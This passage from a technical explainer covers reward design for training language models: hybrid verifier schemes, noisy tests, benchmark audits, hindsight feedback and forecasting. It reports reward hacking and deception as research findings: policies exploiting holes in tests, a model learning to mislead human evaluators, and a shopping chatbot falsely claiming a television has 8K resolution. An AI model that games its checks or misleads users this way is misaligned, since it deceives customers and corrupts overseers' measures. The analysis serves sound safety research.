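With a = 0.05, answers that fail the check get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers that pass get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the reward model scores two passing answers 0.2 and 0.6, and two failing answers 0.9 and 0.4. Their rewards become 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05. As long as a is below 0.5, every passing answer gets a higher reward than every failing one.

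HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

prompt weight = 0.4 + 2.6 / (1 + exp(−6 × (spread − average spread)))

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt. A prompt with an average spread has a weight of 1.7, and one whose spread is 0.5 below average has a weight of about 0.5. The paper's formula multiplies the rewards by this weight, but that would have no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would cancel the weight. The weight has to multiply the advantages instead, as the paper's name for it, "advantage reweighting", suggests.

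The argument for using both signals is based on how each judged 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule. The best rule accepted none of the wrong responses but only 68.4% of the right ones. With a low acceptance threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right responses but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

Tao's team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell gives the model's average accuracy on four tests that a rule can grade, then on two tests that needed a language model as the grader. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% and 47.1%.

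| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. It also had the highest average with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, beating the better of the two alternatives by 2 to 6 points. After training on the hard-to-verify problems with the verifier alone, the first model did slightly worse on the rule-graded tests than before training. The label "hard to verify" is loose, because the team chose problems on which the rule had rejected a sampled answer, and some of those answers may have been wrong.

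Ordinary weighted sums of the same two signals did much worse than HERO. With verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their accuracy on the rule-graded tests was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, about the same as or below the verifier alone. HERO still reached 60.8% without its prompt weights, so most of its advantage over the sums comes from keeping passes and failures apart.

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two tests that needed a model as grader, accuracy was 62.2% with plain verdicts, 65.2% when the reward model ranked only the passes, 68.4% when it ranked only the failures, and 73.2% when it ranked both. The test has only 250 problems, with one answer to each, so a difference of 4 points is about one standard error. The 11-point gain from ranking both is therefore more convincing than the order of the two results in between.

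Confining the reward model's scores to a narrow band protects the policy less than it seems to. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so when every response in a group fails, the width of the band makes no difference. Apart from the prompt weight, the update is then the same as with the reward model alone, which is dangerous on hard problems. When Tao and colleagues trained on the hard problems with only the reward model, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard math test fell from about 75% to below 20%, and then to almost zero.

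For the 4-billion-parameter model, HERO's lead over the reward model was smallest on the hard problems. The 2026 conference version of *Hybrid Reinforcement* attributes this to the verifier rarely accepting an answer on those problems, which leaves many groups with only failures. But the weaker model gained most on the same problems, so this explanation may be incomplete. A team that distrusts its reward model on such prompts can skip groups with no accepted answer, or divide by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation so that small differences in reward are not magnified.

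Tao's team also tested whether the reward model scored answers that passed the verifier above those that failed, and it usually did. But HERO uses the model to rank answers within each group, and the test doesn't measure how well it does that. All the experiments were in math, where rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer. If a verifier often passes bad work, HERO will rank that work above good answers that the verifier rejected.

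### Optimizing one signal within a limit on the other

Some failures are tolerable up to a certain rate. A team might want the highest average reward-model score for which at least 95% of answers pass. The standard way to train for this is to maximize

average score + λ × (pass rate − 0.95)

and to adjust λ along the way, raising it whenever the pass rate is below 95% and lowering it, but never below zero, whenever the pass rate is above. This is a weighted sum whose weight training sets automatically.

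In the earlier example, the wrong answer scored 0.9 and the right one 0.2, each made up half of the starting policy's output, and the KL penalty had β = 0.1. At λ = 0.7 the two answers tie, so half of the trained policy's answers are right. Reaching 95% takes a λ of about 0.99. If the wrong answers then became more polished and scored 1.5, only about 4% of answers would be right with λ fixed at 0.99. An adjustable λ would rise to about 1.59 and restore the 95%.

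Developers can also maximize the outcome check and use the learned reward as a constraint. If a coding assistant's explanations are already good enough, its developers can maximize the pass rate on hidden tests and require only that the average reward-model score stay at its present level. Training then does not reward the assistant for making its explanations more persuasive.

A limit on the average failure rate does not control which answers fail. Under a 5% limit, all the failures could come from one customer's projects or one rare programming language. Setting a separate limit for each type of task or failure reduces this risk, but each limit needs enough outcomes to measure its rate. Where a single failure is unacceptable, it is better to use the learned reward to rank only the answers that pass the verifier, provided the verifier can recognize the failure.

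### Tasks that a program can only partly check

A program can check whether a summary of scientific literature cites real papers and is in the right language, but deciding whether it picked out the important findings takes judgment.

Two reports from the Chinese company StepFun describe rewards for such tasks. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), a learned model compares open-ended answers in pairs, and rules restrict what it can reward. An answer with a fabricated reference or link gets zero, and one that switches languages or claims unjustified certainty gets a penalty. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar system that gives zero for any of these three faults. A good enough answer can outweigh a penalty, but no amount of style can make up for a zero, so a zero works like the requirement to pass.

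A team can sensibly require a pass on any property that a program can check reliably and that quality elsewhere can't make up for. The reward model can score properties that come in degrees and that people judge well by reading. For the bug-fixing assistant, the fix must pass the hidden tests and leave unrelated files alone, while the reward model scores the clarity of the explanation. Security matters just as much, but tests cover it poorly and raters miss problems, so neither the tests nor the reward model is enough and the team should have experts audit the fixes for security flaws.

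Grading with a rubric falls between running a test and scoring an overall impression. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria and bases the reward on which of them the answer meets. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

Rubrics have the same weighting problem as any sum. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 2 points each for a calm tone, plain language, a list of risk factors and a follow-up question. An answer that meets every criterion except the first gets 8 of 13 points, or 0.62, while one that only says to call an ambulance gets 0.38. To prevent this, the essential criterion must outweigh all the others combined, or the reward must be zero when the answer fails it.

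Breaking a judgment into separate criteria can make it much more accurate, especially if code can check them. The instruction check in Peng and colleagues' system is in effect a rubric graded by small programs, and it outperformed a single overall score by the 15 points reported above. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalize faulty steps in math solutions that an answer check would have accepted because their final answers were correct.

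### How the policy drifts where nothing is checked

Language mixing in DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a simple case of drift. The rules for R1-Zero rewarded right answers in the right format, and nothing rewarded staying in one language. DeepSeek tested a remedy on a smaller model by adding a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Without this reward, language consistency gradually got worse during training. With it, consistency held steady, math performance stayed about the same, and coding got slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer readable answers.

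Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model less honest about its uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such a reward encourages the model to guess when it is unsure. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. One remedy is to have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and to subtract (q − result)² from the reward, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 when it states 0.3 and 0.57 when it states 0.9.

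Examples may help when no one can write a rule for the missing property. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a signal learned from human demonstrations to the verifiable reward, and reports that the policy stays as accurate as with RLVR while its answers remain closer to the way people write.

Ranking the passing answers with a reward model gives that model control over everything the verifier doesn't check. In the shop example, some code passed every test but merged customers who shared an email address. Suppose 20% of the passing answers have this fault, and the reward model scores them 0.9 because their code is shorter and tidier, while it scores the sound answers 0.5. With the verifier alone, the closed-form optimum leaves the fault at 20% of passing answers. If the reward model ranks them, the fault rises to 36% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.1, though the pass rate looks excellent in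 all three cases.

The reward model would have helped if it had scored the faulty code lower. Before using it to rank answers that pass the tests, a team can therefore run Luo and colleagues' check on a few hundred of those answers, with experts labeling the faults that the tests miss. If the faulty answers score higher on average than the sound ones, the team can write a test for the fault or use the verifier alone.

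## How accurate an outcome check has to be

When a verifier decides which answers the reward model ranks, the verifier's mistakes affect the policy. Its *false positive rate*, a, is the share of bad answers it accepts, and its *false negative rate*, b, is the share of good answers it rejects. Training can still work with surprisingly high rates of both if the mistakes are random, but even a very low rate can ruin the result if the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

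### When the errors are random

Suppose that every bad answer has the same chance a of passing and every good answer has the same chance b of failing. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A good answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a bad one earns a. If the true reward is 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, one formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

The leading a is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change which answers training favors. The factor 1 − a − b is the difference in average reward between good and bad answers. While a + b is below 1, good answers still receive more reward on average, so errors weaken the learning signal without reversing it. At a + b = 1 the verdicts carry no information, and above 1 training favors bad answers.

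With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1, a gap of 0.7. In the closed-form optimum, shrinking all reward differences to 70% has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty β by 0.7. A β of 0.1 then acts like one of about 0.14, and lowering it to 0.07 would compensate.

If a team knows both rates, it can also recover the true reward on average by using

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

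With the same rates, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7 = 9/7 and a failure becomes −0.1/0.7 = −1/7. A good answer passes 80% of the time, so it averages 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1. A bad answer passes 10% of the time, so it averages 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.

In the bug-fixing example, experts agreed with the hidden tests on 46 of 50 passes and 44 of 50 failures. These are rates among passes and failures, while a and b are rates among good and bad fixes, so converting them requires the pass rate, which is 52%. Of every 1,000 fixes, about 520 pass, of which 478 are good and 42 bad. Of the 480 that fail, 58 are good and 422 bad. The false positive rate is therefore 42/464, or 9%, and the false negative rate is 58/536, or 11%, which makes the gap 0.80.

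Random errors in the outcome check increase the number of samples needed. For a policy that succeeds half the time, measuring the success rate as precisely as a perfect check would takes 1.6 times as many attempts if the false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, about 6 times as many if they are 30%, and 25 times as many if they are 40%. Training probably needs a similar increase, because it also relies on samples to determine which answers do better.

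On hard tasks, false positives are far more harmful than false negatives. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time, a 10% false negative rate raises the number of attempts needed by only about 11%, while a 10% false positive rate raises it twelvefold, because nearly all the passes are then mistakes. At a success rate of 99%, false negatives cause the twelvefold increase and false positives cause the 11% increase.

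### Training on deliberately corrupted tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training tolerates. They used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. Their main policy, the language model Qwen3 8B, trained on 374 exercises with GRPO and wrote 16 programs for each. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed, and an answer without a code block got a fixed penalty. During training, they switched some test results from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. They evaluated the policy on 90 other exercises, using the correct test results.

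The team inverted results in four ways, each with a 10% chance. The table gives the final reward on the 90 exercises, with the number of training runs in brackets.

| What the team inverted together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All three results for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
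| One test's result for one program | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Errors that affect single programs seem to do more harm than errors that affect the whole group, although several of these figures come from a single run. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the difference. Suppose that one of 16 programs is right and the reward is pass or fail. If the whole group's verdicts are inverted 10% of the time, the right program gets all the credit in the other 90% of cases. All the advantages change sign when the verdicts are inverted, so the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. If each verdict is inverted separately 10% of the time, the 15 wrong programs produce 1.5 false passes on average, so the right program typically shares its credit with one or two wrong ones.

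The team tested whole-group inversions on Qwen3 8B at rates up to 50% and averaged the last two evaluations of each run. Clean training reached an average of 0.890, up from 0.487 before training.

| Chance of inversion | Change from clean training (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

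The paper's title is stronger than these intervals justify, since they allow a loss of about 3 points even at 10% noise. The intervals also reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 exercises, so results on new exercises are even less certain. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, one run with clean rewards and one with 30% noise had similar scores.

All this noise was milder than real verifier errors in one important way. Plesner and colleagues resampled it each time the policy attempted an exercise, whereas a test suite that lacks a case makes the same mistake every time. They state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

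In another of their experiments, which is closer to real conditions, a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, which were not run. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, which looks like over-optimization. Inverting 40% of the groups had lowered the best score less, to 0.817.

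A larger share of what the smaller judge accepted was wrong. Both judges accepted over 90% of the results that really passed, so rejecting good code was not the smaller judge's main fault. But the team did only one run per judge and measured each judge on its own policy's outputs, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the smaller judge's faults did the damage.

### Correcting for known error rates

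*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to correct for verifier errors in math training. The first, *backward correction*, is the formula above. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, and standard GRPO cancels both changes, so the correction has no effect there. Cai's team therefore scaled the corrected rewards by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. The correction also amplifies noise when a + b is close to 1. For example, if both error rates are 40%, a pass gets a reward of 3 and a failure gets −2.

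The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, b. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by b and the update for a rejected one by b − 1. If b = 0.2, the average weight for a good answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the false positive rate, a, is 0.1, the average weight for a bad answer is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training pushes down only the bad answers, which makes good ones more probable.

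To estimate b during training, the team added an appeals procedure. A rule-based checker grades every answer, and a small language model re-examines a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The language model reviews 60 of the rejected answers and judges 10 of them correct, which suggests that about 100 of the 600 were wrongly rejected. The estimated false negative rate is 100/(400 + 100), or 20%. The team smoothed this estimate over successive training steps because the policy keeps changing. The procedure assumes that the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer and that the language model's judgments are correct. If half of its 10 reversals were mistakes, the true rate would be about 11%.

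The table gives average accuracy on six sets of math problems, without any artificial noise.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
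| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the appeals simply to overturn rejections did worse than the plain checker on three of the four policies, possibly because the second model also accepted wrong answers.

It isn't clear that these gains come from knowing b. The forward weights are the observed reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of an update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The benefit must then come from how training behaves with few samples and capped updates, or from dropping GRPO's usual scaling. In a test with artificial noise, accuracy barely changed when they used values of b from 0.1 to 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. A team that wants to copy the method should compare it with an uncorrected reward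 that uses the same scaling.

Cai's team also tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training without corrections lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with them raised it to between 31% and 32%. This is encouraging, but the errors were mild. Even in the worst format, the verifier accepted 55% of right answers, so right answers still received a much higher average reward than wrong ones.

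### When the same mistake always pays

Suppose a policy solves a hard task in 0.01% of its attempts and, in another 0.1%, exploits a hole in otherwise perfect tests. A million attempts would produce 100 solutions and 1,000 exploits. All 1,100 earn the full reward, so ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are exploits.

The false positive rate here is only about 0.1%, and the false negative rate is zero. If the errors were random, the learning signal would keep 99.9% of its strength. Each wrong answer would earn 0.001 on average and each right one 1, and at β = 0.1 the closed-form optimum would solve the task 69% of the time. With the exploit, the optimum at the same β solves the task 9% of the time and cheats 87% of the time. About 96% of its wrong answers pass, so the false positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 96% even though the tests haven't changed.

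The correction formula doesn't help, because it gives both the exploit and the real solution a corrected reward of 1. Cai and colleagues show that the bias left after their corrections depends on how the verdict covaries, among equally correct answers, with the features that training can reinforce. They suggest checking whether superficial features predict the verifier's mistakes, and cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

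When successes are rare, a team is more likely to find exploits by auditing accepted attempts than by auditing a random sample of all attempts. A random sample of 1,000 attempts would contain about one exploit, which is easy to miss, while about nine of every ten accepted attempts would be exploits. Checking even a handful of accepted answers by hand is therefore one of the easiest precautions.

The bug-fixing team has a milder version of this problem. In its pilot, the pass rate rose from 52% to 61%. If the tests' errors were random, the share of good fixes would have risen by 9/0.80, or about 11 points, yet customers reopened almost as many bugs as before. The team should therefore repeat the expert check on the new policy's fixes. Suppose the experts now judge 40 of 50 passes to be good instead of 46, with no change among the failures. The share of good fixes would then be 0.61 × 0.80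 + 0.39 × 0.12, or about 53.5%, which is practically the same as before the pilot, and nearly all of the rise in the pass rate would have come from bad fixes that pass the tests.

### Errors that slow training down, and errors that help

How much harm an error does also depends on how common the affected outputs are. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In their simplest setting, every output has its own adjustable number, and the output's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Training changes the number at a rate of

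probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

As in Luo and colleagues' check, an output becomes more likely only if its reward is above average, but the probabilities of common outputs change much faster than those of rare ones. This leads to the following classification.

| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets more than the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn the bad output |
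| A bad output gets less than the best one but more than average, and is more common than the best | Harmful | Training can stall on the bad output |
| An output gets the wrong reward, but it is below average | Usually benign | The output loses probability anyway |
| A very rare output gets the wrong reward | Benign for a limited time | Rare outputs have little influence on the updates |
| A mediocre output gets too little, and is more common than the best | Can be beneficial | Training moves directly towards the best output |

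An error in the reward can sometimes help. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is about −0.82. Training pushes the policy towards an output in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That push is 0.1 × 1.62, or 0.16, for the mediocre output and 0.001 × 1.82, or 0.0018, for the best one, which is about 90 times weaker. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre output first. By then the average is close to 0.8, so the best output has only a small advantage and hardly ever appears. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the best output is the only one above average, and training moves towards it from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily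 long if the best output is rare enough.

The benefit is faster training. With unlimited training, the correct reward would also lead to the best output, at least in this simple setting.

Rarity protects less against exploits than readers may infer from the table. The guarantee for rare outputs covers only a fixed length of training, and the probability below which an output counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially as that length grows. In the example of the exploited tests, the exploit was ten times as common as the solution and earned the same reward, so training reinforced it ten times as strongly. Without a KL penalty, its lead over the solution would grow during training.

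In a practical case, Shang's team trained a small language model on prompts with two formatting requirements, using either partial credit (half a point for each requirement met) or a strict reward (one point only for meeting both). When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the strict reward taught both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. However, a strict reward is useful only if the policy sometimes earns it. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded where the strict reward failed, which fits the results for the search agents described earlier.

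The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy. Shang and colleagues also used the theory to improve the usual accuracy score for reward models, by ignoring ranking mistakes in which the worse answer scores below the policy's average. The new score was usually better at predicting which of 13 reward models would produce the best policy. But its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4, so a team still has to run a pilot and measure the outcome.

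### Error rates in two coding benchmarks

Real test suites can be much less accurate than their reputation suggests. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model has to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project and is graded by hidden tests. Experts screened the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair tests, but many remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

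OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had assorted problems. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

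The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 tasks that o3 found hard, which are 27.6% of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks outside the hard group. The figure also can't serve as b in the formulas above, because it is a share of tasks, and a faulty test may reject every correct fix or only some of them.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, this figure covers the 731 public tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 59.4%, which came from a subset chosen for its difficulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading,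 and reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The damage from training on such tasks would depend on the fault. A test that rejects every attempt wastes computing power but teaches GRPO nothing false, since every attempt in the group gets the same verdict. A test that accepts only fixes with a certain function name is worse, because it rewards guessing or remembering the name. OpenAI found signs of this in its evaluations. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that the task didn't state, memorized from the project's release notes.

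The audit of SWE-bench Verified provides little evidence about false positives, where tests accept bad work, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed. That selection is better suited to finding tests that reject correct work. A team that needs both error rates needs experts to examine passes as well as failures.

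## Using consequences that appear after the rating

A hidden test returns a result within minutes, but some faults in a bug fix take months to appear. A rater who scores the fix today is partly guessing how it will turn out, and the policy can influence that guess through the explanation the rater has just read. Training for high ratings may produce better fixes, or it may only make raters more optimistic about them.

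### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A small language model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points with one reward model and 9.4 with another, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. In a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests, approval rose by 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness.

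These results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. A reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could only reward arguments for sounding plausible, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. When the reanalysis gave the policy and the reward model the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

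The reanalysis covered one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen's team responded that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either. The experiment still illustrates what can happen when nobody giving feedback can see what makes an answer right, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in a well-built training run.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

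One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. They distinguish two estimates of how well a conversation serves a user:

foresight value = average utility over the situations the user believes possible after the conversation

hindsight value = average utility over the situations a world model considers possible

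The world model is a language model that predicts what happens next. The utility is the same in both lines, but the policy's words can change the user's beliefs. If the world model isn't given the conversation, those words can't affect its predictions about the product.

The main test was a shopping task. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and prefers a low price, but only the chatbot can see the full product details. The customer's true utility is

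- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- (lowest price of any suitable product) / (price paid) for buying a suitable one

In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed. Buying C has a utility of 1, buying A has a utility of 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, and buying B has a utility of −1 if an unlisted feature counts as missing. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it, whereas a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

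During training, a 70-billion-parameter language model served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. For hindsight feedback, the evaluator was shown whether the customer's purchase met the requirement and then picked which of two chatbots had served the customer better. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but the utility was 0.18.

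Liang's team then tested an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, half of whom used each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

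A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The difference in utility is more than five standard errors if we treat every participant as independent. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written chatbot replies, so the evidence is narrower than a sample of 200 people suggests. The participants also received their requirements from the researchers and didn't spend their own money.

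Hindsight feedback also leaves out the outcomes of options the user didn't choose. In one failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and would have learned that it met the requirement, but not that a cheaper one existed. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, so the loss was small, but hindsight feedback can't correct it. Liang's team also tried showing the evaluator full information about every option, which works in a simulation but is rarely possible afterwards in real life.

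### Can the policy influence the simulator?

The simulator doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, and the chatbot can either admit this, so that the customer buys nothing, or claim that it has 8K. If the claim makes the customer 95% confident that it does, the foresight value of lying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0 for honesty. If a simulator wrongly reports that the television has 8K in 20% of cases, whatever the chatbot said, the average value of lying is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, which is lower than the value of honesty.

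The argument holds only if the simulator's predictions don't depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulator is given the conversation and treats the claim as true 70% of the time, lying is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and training favors it again. Liang and colleagues say that developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. In their experiment, replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12.

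Even if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the policy can still exploit the simulator's mistakes by steering customers towards products it gets wrong, though it can't change the mistakes themselves. If the simulator always treats unlisted features as present, the policy can earn a high reward by recommending products with short descriptions. Flattery may also still raise the rating, because the evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome.

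Experiments with simulated users suggest that the risk is real. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent to help users played by a language model. With little randomness in the simulated user's replies, the agent's reward rose faster and higher. Its score with that simulator stayed high, but its performance rose and then fell when a different language model played the user. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users often agree with the policy's errors and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users.

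*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) collected 441 pairs of plans that a policy had written for identical prompts, where a simulator had awarded points to only one plan in each pair. The policy couldn't reliably tell which plan had earned the points, and the paper takes this as evidence that the policy was not simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. This is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable whether or not the policy can explain why they earned a reward.

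A team that trains on simulated outcomes should therefore test the policy with a different simulator and collect some real outcomes. The audit method described earlier works well here, with simulated outcomes as the scores and a random sample of real outcomes as the labels.

### Training on questions that events settle

Forecasting offers real outcomes without a simulator. A policy states the probability that something will happen, and the developers wait to find out. The usual penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between stated confidence and result described earlier as a remedy for guessing. If the true probability is p and the policy states q, the average penalty is

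p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term comes from luck, which the forecaster can't change, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated questions. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date.

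Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, because it divides reward differences by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and a group contains two forecasts of 90% and two of 100%. If the event happens, the forecasts of 100% have a better Brier score by only 0.01. If it doesn't, their score is worse by 0.19, so they do worse on average. But the division turns both differences into advantages of plus or minus 1. The forecasts of 100% then gain 1 nine times out of ten and lose 1 the other time, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

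Without this division, only 7.9% of forecasts were extreme, but some answers drifted into gibberish or switched languages. Turtel's team penalized both. The final results below are from 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
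| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap to the market, which remained clearly better than every model. The trained model's lead over o1 was small, and a version trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199, close to o1.

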